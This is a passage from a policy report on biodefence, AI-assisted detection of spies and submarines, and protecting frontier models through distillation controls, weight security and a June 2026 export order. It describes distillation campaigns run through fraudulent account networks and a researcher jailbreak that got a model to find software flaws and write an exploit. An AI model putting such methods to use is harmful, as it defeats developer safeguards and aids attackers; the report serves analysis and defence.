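Masks, air filters and germicidal light need no genetic sequencing, design work or clinical trial for each new disease, so a country that already has them in place can use them from the first day. Even partial protection helps. If cases double every two weeks and patients infect others a week after catching the disease, each patient infects an average of 1.4 people. Cutting transmission by 30 percent brings that just below one, and the outbreak slowly shrinks. With a cut of only 15 percent, the outbreak still grows, but it has a tenth as many cases at day 100 as it would have had without the cut.

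A well-fitted N95 mask filters out at least 95 percent of the particles used to certify it, though many people wear masks badly or not at all. Air filters and ventilation need less cooperation from the public. If an infected person breathes out germs at a steady rate, doubling the rate at which the room removes them, for example from three air changes an hour to six, halves their level in the air.

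Germicidal light can do much better under test conditions. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Lamps using far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, cut the level of live bacteria by 98.4 percent, the same effect as adding 184 air changes an hour. Infections in a real building might not fall by as much, because people also infect each other at close range and in places without lamps. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs, so rooms still need ventilation.

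None of these measures would stop a disease that spreads through food or insect bites. Broad-spectrum drugs could help, because one drug may work against a whole family of viruses. In August 2026 the government raised a prize for such drugs to $150 million and chose nine early winners, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). The winners' targets include the mosquito-borne viruses that cause dengue and Zika. The FDA has not yet approved a broad-spectrum drug for these virus families.

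Project BioShield, the main federal fund for buying emergency medicines, can spend its special reserve only on those for agents that the government has formally declared a threat. An engineered virus would not be declared a threat until someone had identified it. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, asks Congress to remove the restriction to declared threats.

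### Whether to share the response with a rival

If the United States publishes a vaccine design, China can use it too. A rival that can protect its own people may be less afraid of an epidemic, and that fear has been one reason not to start one. But a state that plans an attack already has the pathogen and can begin work on its own vaccine before attacking. Keeping the American design secret would do little to stop that state and would leave everyone else unprotected for longer.

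Sharing also helps the country that shares. Moderna could design its vaccine in January 2020 because Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had released the virus's genetic sequence. Any contagious disease that circulates in China can mutate there and return to the United States. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) argues that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on international collaboration, especially between the United States and China.

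Both governments, however, are now moving to restrict exchanges in biotechnology. *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in October China proposed limits on exporting some biotechnology, including platforms for cell and gene therapy. That month the Trump administration proposed banning American equity investments in Chinese biotechnology companies. NSCEB supports the American plan because its review of 57 licensing deals found that Western drug companies were passing money and development skills to Chinese partners at ever earlier stages. That is a reason to be careful about sharing factories and know-how, but a much weaker reason to withhold a virus's sequence or a finished vaccine. Even the commission recommends working with China on biosafety "where prudent", and Sherwood-Randall proposes a formal dialogue with Beijing on biological risks,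 modelled on earlier talks about nuclear terrorism.

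## Finding agents and submarines: secrets that AI analysis could expose

Intelligence officers and missile submarines stay safe mainly because a rival can't pick out the officers among millions of ordinary travellers or the submarines in a large, noisy ocean. Finding either means detecting a few faint signals in an enormous amount of data, which AI is good at. Public evidence suggests that AI threatens spies much more than it threatens submarines.

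### How data exposes an intelligence officer

A CIA case officer abroad usually poses as a diplomat or businessperson and secretly meets local people who supply information, whom intelligence services call agents. The FBI calls the main threat to these meetings "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people with things, events or places. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) lists five kinds of data: camera images, signals from phones and other devices, payments, travel records and online activity.

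Records that mean little on their own can expose an agent when combined. Suppose a camera films a diplomat leaving a metro station just after a local official nearby has switched off a phone. This is probably a coincidence if it happens once, but nine instances in four years of records would suggest that the two are meeting secretly. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* describes how the investigative group Bellingcat exposed the Russian agents who poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. One of them had turned on his phone on the night of the poisoning, and it connected to a mast just north of Navalny's hotel.

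Criminals can also use phone and camera data to find informants. In 2018 a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel watched the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get call and location records, then followed the official through the city's cameras to see who the official met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel intimidated potential informants and killed some of them.

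AI helps security services mostly by saving time, because they have had far more recordings than their staff could examine. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's own journal, former case officer Mulligan (2026) explains that software can now recognise faces, process intercepted speech and flag a passer-by who may have taken something from an officer's hand. It can also search old recordings. If an officer hides a package and an agent collects it a week later, cameras may have filmed both visits. A meeting that looked safe in 2020 may expose someone when a better model searches the archive, much as a stored encrypted message may be decrypted later.

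### The losses in China and the stolen personnel files

The worst known American losses of agents came before modern AI. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had named them or China had broken into the CIA's system for communicating with them. A former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to spy for China, but his plea did not settle how China found the sources.

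In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, along with 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials blamed China. The theft came too late to explain the losses of 2010 to 2012, but it could help identify CIA officers posing as diplomats. The CIA kept its employees' records elsewhere, so a supposed diplomat missing from the stolen files might stand out. The agency reportedly withdrew some officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution.

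### What officials said in 2025 and 2026

Some people in the FBI and CIA told the Justice Department's auditors that the surveillance threat was "existential". Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that running spy networks had become "much harder, more expensive and more manpower-intensive", and that officers and their agents now face an "electronic gantlet". *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American technology policy group SCSP, warned that China and other adversaries were already moving to use AI on a large scale, which made some classic methods nearly impossible to use safely.

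Mulligan still expects human spying to become more valuable. As AI makes satellite images and intercepted messages cheap for everyone, a well-placed source may be one of the few remaining advantages. The argument is reasonable, though Mulligan is a former case officer and can be expected to make it. It also fits with the warnings, because a source can become both more valuable and harder to protect.

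### A hundred officers among a million visitors

Suppose a million foreigners visit a country each year and 100 of them are intelligence officers. The security service has software that flags 99 percent of the officers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 99 officers and 9,999 innocent visitors, so only about 1 flagged person in 100 would be an officer. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01 percent, the software would flag about 100 innocent visitors, and about half the flagged people would be officers.

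In general, let p be the share of visitors who are officers, d the share of officers the software catches, and f the share of innocent visitors it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is an officer is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

| Invented case | Officers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
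| 1% false alarms, every officer caught | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.01% false alarms, half the officers caught | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |
| 1% false alarms, among 1,000 embassy staff who include all 100 officers | 99 | 9 | 11 in 12 |

Cutting false alarms changes the odds far more than catching the last officer does. This matters because somebody has to investigate each flagged person. If following one suspect takes 20 people, the service needs about 200,000 people in the first case and 4,000 in the fourth. AI could also make following suspects cheaper, for example with small drones, which would let the service tolerate more false alarms.

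More data can make the search worse. If the service runs ten independent checks, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and flags anyone who fails any of them, it will flag about 96,000 innocent visitors. Extra data helps when it removes errors. Suppose the service flags only people who fail both a camera check and a phone check. If innocent people fail the two independently, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.01 percent, and the service still catches 98 percent of the officers. In practice the rate falls less because the errors overlap. Someone having a secret affair, for example, may behave oddly on camera and also switch off their phone.

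The last row shows why stolen personnel files are so useful. They reduce the number of people to search through, so even mediocre software works well. Mulligan gives the example of an officer who passes on a memory card by gluing it inside a paper cup and dropping the cup as litter. A security service can't inspect every dropped cup in a city, but it can inspect those dropped by known or suspected officers. Mulligan therefore thinks that officers without diplomatic cover will matter more, and that a traitor who sells a list of names could do catastrophic damage.

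### What it takes to find a submarine

Missile submarines let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack, as long as the attacker can't find them. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why sound is still the main way to detect them. Machinery and propellers make noise, which carries a long way in water. Passive sonar listens for that noise, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. But modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

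| Method | What it detects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | The submarine's own noise | Submarines are getting quieter and oceans noisier |
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull | The submarine can hear the searcher from much farther away |
| Magnetic detector | The steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field | Works only at short range |
| Satellite radar | Faint wakes on the surface | Slow, deep submarines leave little trace |
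| Laser | Light reflected from the hull, or changes at the surface | Now limited to depths of about 200 metres |

AI can help find submarines by picking weak sounds out of background noise and combining reports from many sensors. The United States, Britain and Australia are working on AI to sort sonar data in the hunt for Chinese submarines, according to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024). DW reports that Chinese developers want to connect an AI submarine-hunting system to swarms of drones, surface ships and underwater robots.

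Submarine hunters have the same problem with false alarms as spy hunters. Stefanick notes that a wide search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, even one false alarm per million decisions adds up to 24 a day, perhaps with no real detections. Less sensitive software raises fewer false alarms but also misses quieter submarines.

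The other obstacle is the size of the ocean. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. To take an invented example, a sensor that can hear a submarine 10 kilometres away covers about 314 square kilometres, so covering 30 million would take at least 95,000 sensors. Halving the range quadruples the number of sensors needed, so if quieter machinery cut it to 5 kilometres, the total would rise to about 380,000. Global warming may also help submarines hide. In simulations, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warmer seas would shorten the range of sonar in most of the areas studied.

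Searching nearby seas is more realistic. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, describes China's "Transparent Ocean" project, which has five layers: seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI to combine their data. Horowitz said the system was still in development and thought a fully transparent ocean unlikely, partly because sending data underwater is so hard. But even partial success around Taiwan could make it harder for American attack submarines to operate there. Those submarines have to come close to China to sink ships or hit targets on land, whereas missile submarines can stay thousands of miles away.

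Chinese missile submarines are probably noisier than American ones, and they stay in seas near home, where Chinese ships, aircraft and sensors can protect them. The American navy therefore has a much smaller but more dangerous area to search. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be highly certain of finding the submarines when a crisis began.

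### Mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. These launchers are easier to see than submarines, and states have many pictures they can use to train software to recognise them. But the launchers can move. If a satellite detected one an hour ago and it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within an area of about 11,300 square kilometres, or less if it has to stay on roads. After ten minutes, the area is only 314 square kilometres. If satellites pass over six times as often, the area to search or bomb is therefore 36 times smaller.

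Mobile missile launchers can be protected cheaply. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani pointed out that launchers can hide under bridges or netting, move at night and travel alongside decoys. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that earlier studies had assumed crews were careless, and that simple changes to how they operate would keep launchers safe. But many launchers stay at their bases in peacetime, so a surprise attack could catch them before they scattered.

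### Are retaliatory forces becoming findable?

Most recent specialist work suggests that AI analysis will not expose submarines. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years or more. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) found that of the new technologies people worry about, only AI applied to passive sonar was likely to help find them, and that the gains so far were gradual. In a talk on the same work, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained that better quantum sensors would not address the limits that now matter, and that lasers and satellites would need implausibly large advances.

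David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, disagrees and thinks the oceans may become transparent in the 2030s. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in more detail that a disarming attack has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI might make military equipment ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then afford huge numbers of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and interceptors to stop any missiles that survived.

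Pimpale's figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examined, production was 31 to 51 percent of spending, and the rest was research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require AI to make production several times cheaper. Pimpale has some evidence that it could, since a satellite part that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

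The sceptics' case also depends on no country secretly gaining a very large lead in AI research. Sanchez judged the sonar algorithms described in public research, and Stefanick expected the rival powers' sensors to improve roughly in parallel. A large secret lead would not make seawater any clearer, but it could make sensors much cheaper and leave the other side little time to respond.

Even then, an attacker would have to find everything at once. If it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, there would still be about a 10 percent chance that at least one survived. Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each one, and it could never rehearse the attack. From the 1960s to the 1980s the American navy was good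 at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it was never good enough for a disarming attack.

### Why fear alone is dangerous

A government doesn't know what its rival's AI can find. If it suspects that its submarines and launchers are exposed, it may prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Pimpale says missiles fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away could arrive in ten minutes. With so little time, leaders might launch because of a faulty sensor. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

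China has long had reason to worry, because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American one. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007), a Tsinghua University researcher, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track Chinese launchers continuously, but concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because of the size of the American arsenal. If China sent its launchers out of their bases during a crisis to protect them, Washington might think it was preparing to attack.

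Reassurance is difficult because the United States can't easily prove that it is unable to find something, but it could behave more carefully. In a war over Taiwan, American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might accidentally find missile submarines. Stefanick cites advice that the United States consider limiting such hunts to reduce the risk of nuclear war, even if that put it at some military disadvantage.

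### Ways to stay hidden

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that new technology can help the side that is hiding as well as the side searching. The simplest way to hide is to add decoys. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and an army can build dummy launchers. If a rival can't tell ten real submarines from 90 decoys, only one in ten of its detections will be a real submarine. AI may learn to spot crude decoys, so the decoys will have to improve too.

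States can also fake communications. Mulligan imagines a country that produces ten fake phone calls for every real one of interest to spies. Only 1 in 11 of these calls would be real, and a listener who couldn't tell them apart might act on a fake one. But someone inside the government has to know which calls are real, and a foreign service can try to recruit that person.

Leaving fewer traces protects submarines better than it protects people. The American navy is building the Columbia class to be even harder to detect than its current missile submarines, but a person who leaves no digital traces looks suspicious. "The more you try to hide, the more you stand out," a former CIA officer named Brown says in Station HYPO's *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide* (2025). An officer therefore needs an ordinary phone and an ordinary online past. A convincing ten-year past takes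 ten years to build honestly, and a rival that has kept old copies of websites may notice a false one, so deploying this defence can take longer than any plausible lead in AI would last.

Officers may also return to older methods, such as using a dropped paper cup to communicate, which leaves no electronic message to intercept. The officer has to throw the cup like real litter, because software may flag a person placing it carefully. Some exposure is permanent, because an officer can change names and phones but not the fingerprints in a stolen file.

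### AI in the agencies' own analysis

American agencies also use AI to search for other countries' secrets. According to the Aspen Institute (2024), AI helps them manage the large volume of data from modern sensors and helps officers draw conclusions from it, in counterintelligence and covert action as well as ordinary analysis. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, so some launchers may be visible in images that nobody has examined.

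Mulligan suggests further uses for AI, such as choosing meeting places, preparing officers to persuade a particular agent, and assessing strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets. One laboratory system distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy. If 5 of every 100 such visitors were genuine, a system that accurate would accept about seven people, five of them genuine. If accuracy fell to 80 percent outside the laboratory, the system would accept 23, only four of them genuine, and turn away one genuine source.

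AI can also mislead intelligence agencies. A dishonest agent can use a chatbot to invent plausible reports and forge supporting documents, which few people could do well before. Agencies that adopt AI quickly therefore still need people and independent sources to check its output.

Slow adoption is also risky. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared a force that absorbs it badly to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Mulligan worries that a case officer who heard a contact mention advanced chip-making equipment might not realise it was worth reporting, so he wants every officer to have basic training in AI.

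The FBI's response to surveillance shows how slowly an agency can act even when it accepts that the danger is serious. In December 2022, the inspector general warned the bureau that its efforts were disjointed. The FBI formed a team the next month and had a draft plan by September 2023. When the audit came out in June 2025, senior managers were still reviewing that plan, the long-term strategy was unfinished, and many of the advanced courses that teach staff to protect themselves remained optional. In those two and a half years, AI models improved a great deal, and an FBI employee could still have made the mistakes that exposed the official in Mexico City.

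## Keeping frontier models out of a rival's hands: distillation, theft and the June 2026 export order

A rival can gain a frontier capability without inventing it. It can train its own model on a better model's answers (distillation), steal the weights, or recruit or plant someone inside the company that made them. It can also smuggle in chips and do the training itself. In 2026 the American government tried to block some of these methods, most drastically in June, when it barred every foreigner from Anthropic's two newest models.

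| Route | What the rival gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Training data that passes on some of a model's skills | The weights, and usually the original's full ability |
| Stolen weights | The whole model, to run in private | Chips to run it on, and the know-how to build the next one |
| Recruited or planted staff | Code, designs and knowledge of what works | A trained model, unless the person also takes the weights |
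| Smuggled chips | Computing power to train and run models | The methods and data |

### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. A large model shown a photograph might put the chance of a dog at 90 percent, a wolf at 9 and a cat at 1. A small model trained to reproduce all three numbers learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cats, which it would not have learned from the label "dog" alone.

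Customers of a chatbot usually see only its text, so distillers now collect large numbers of questions and answers and train on those. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation is commonly used today to make training data. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. A distiller can also ask the better model to set tasks or grade answers, so that the weaker model improves by practice and isn't limited to copying.

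In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well distillation works. It trained a small model on about 800,000 examples produced with its much larger model, R1, and the small model then solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard mathematics contest. The same small model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by practice alone, and R1 itself solved 79.8 percent.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

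Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, computer use, vision |
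| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that ran networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. The pattern showed up when many accounts sent near-identical requests about the same narrow skill.

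DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to finished answers, which gave DeepSeek examples of step-by-step thinking to train on. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

All this was probably cheap. To take invented figures, if the average answer was 2,000 tokens long and tokens cost $20 per million, 16 million answers would cost about $640,000.

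Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported chip controls, so it has an interest in making this accusation. It said it traced the accounts through IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish that data for others to check. Other American developers have made similar claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini.

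The government made the same charge on 23 April. In a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies thought the Chinese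 government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it directed them.

### How much of China's progress this explains

American officials have given differing accounts of how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the three agencies considered distillation the core of the companies' approach. A joint investigation by two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, likewise found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. But according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios wrote in his memo that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities and mainly let their makers sell something similar for less.

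Anthropic's counts suggest that some companies could have gained much more from distilling Claude than others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its small copy of R1, so Claude alone can't explain much of DeepSeek's ability. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the number of those training examples, which is plenty to shape a model.

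Copying is least convincing as an explanation for hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, but Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, and the public version refused most hacking requests. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that a new model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also restricted. Chinese laboratories therefore had little chance to question either Anthropic model about hacking. Their models may have learned general programming skills, which help with hacking, from models on open sale, including GPT-5.5. But the laboratories still had to turn those skills into the ability to attack a whole network, probably through the models' own practice.

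Distillation has very likely made Chinese progress faster and cheaper, but little public evidence supports the claim that it is the core of that progress, at least in hacking. If it is not, stopping distillation would only slow Chinese laboratories. Stopping it would also be hard. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American government's plan would worry the laboratories much.

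Anthropic's defences include stricter checks on new customers, software that looks for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and sharing clues with other companies. A developer can also hide a model's detailed reasoning or answer suspicious customers less helpfully. Each of these measures makes the product slightly worse for honest users, and a distiller can return under a new name.

### Stolen weights

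Anyone who steals a model's weights immediately gets its full capabilities and can use it as freely as an open-weight model. But they don't get the developer's chips, and they may not learn enough to build the next model.

The value of a theft depends on how soon the rival would have had an equally good model anyway. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, stealing a newly released model saves the rival about that much time, and stealing an unreleased one saves more. A rival that could steal every new model would have almost no lag, but one successful theft doesn't guarantee another.

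The large size of the weights helps the defender. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could copy out in just over six hours at a billion bits a second. If the laboratory limited the connection to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 26 days, leaving much more time to notice it. A person with physical access could still carry the weights out on a few disks.

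RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. The fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND pictured such an operation as a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. It thought reaching the fifth level would take years of further work and probably government help.

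Anthropic adopted stronger security in May 2025, along with its new biological safeguards. It limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights and required more than one person to approve sensitive access. But its policy at the time did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically targeted the company, the attackers that matter most here. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them has since come to RAND's fifth level. Attackers' own AI keeps getting better at finding ways in, so the same defences offer less protection each year.

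### Recruited and planted staff

Some well-known leaks of model weights did not require a break-in. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights were on the open internet about a week later. In 2024, someone at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model the customer had been testing.

In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material into a notes app, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if Ding was at work. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs large data centres. They could have saved a Chinese company a lot of trial and error,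 but they did not contain a finished model.

Someone who changes jobs also takes useful knowledge along, including which experiments failed, and usually breaks no law. Shutting out foreigners as a precaution would deprive American institutions of many of their top researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, judging by where they took their first degrees, compared with 37 percent from the United States. Many of those from China would otherwise be working for the rival.

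### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The government has both tightened and loosened the rules since then. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

China also obtains chips illegally. A House report from November 2026, summarised in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026), alleges that China uses sophisticated smuggling networks alongside legal purchases because it wants to control the whole AI supply chain. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

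Even 10,000 smuggled chips, the lowest estimate, could matter. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. Ten thousand of them would perform about 4 × 10^18 a second, so the 6.6 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5 would take about six months. If all 140,000 chips in CNAS's middle estimate were in one data centre, the same run would take two weeks. Smuggled chips tend to arrive in small batches and end up in different places, which makes one huge training run difficult, but they can still run hacking agents.

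Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, because a company needs advanced chips both to collect stolen answers at scale and to train on them. The argument holds for a large model trained by attempting millions of tasks, but it is weaker for small models, which need far less computing power to train on good examples.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

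Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign national. Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

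The letter gave little explanation. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Commerce feared use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

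Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. The eight included Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, Moonshot already had the ability that had alarmed Washington.

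Anthropic also argued that no AI company can make its safeguards perfect, so developers would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow way round those safeguards justified a recall. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce had long used such private letters, usually to stop an American company from selling chips or chip-making equipment to a particular Chinese buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth and contrasts it with the administration's earlier hands-off policy. In May 2025 Commerce dropped a Biden-era rule on AI exports because it "would have stifled American innovation".

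Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter had a firm legal basis. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if the foreigner receives the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export controls don't cover.

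The government's best reply would be that a foreigner can extract part of the technology through distillation, by asking the model enough questions. But according to the essay, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Stolen weights would be a much clearer case, but the export category that would have covered them was part of the rule that Commerce dropped in 2025.

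An American company sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter approved "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100, all American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

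DW reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious use. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter stops a larger number of harmless programming requests too, and passes them to an older model.

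### The reaction of allies

The shutdown alarmed American allies more than it seems to have hindered China. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint from British MP Al Carns that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can shut it off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

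A European Commission spokesperson responded more mildly, saying on 14 June that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the case showed why Europe needed more control over its technology (New Space Economy, 2026). *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reported that other allies also saw an urgent need for their own capabilities.

Europe can't replace American models quickly. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Nine days before the order, the Commission proposed tripling Europe's data centre capacity, but over five to seven years. Until then, a European company that distrusts Washington can mostly choose between a weaker European model and a Chinese one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does,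 and that American export controls can't reach them. It said they were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but by the autumn Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched it on AISI's ranges.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might give Washington more leverage now but encourage allies to depend on it less later. The United States also needs those allies to help keep other technology, such as chips, from a rival. Its Pax Silica alliance, which includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, aims to secure the supply of chips and their materials. A government that feels badly treated over AI models may be slower to help enforce chip controls.

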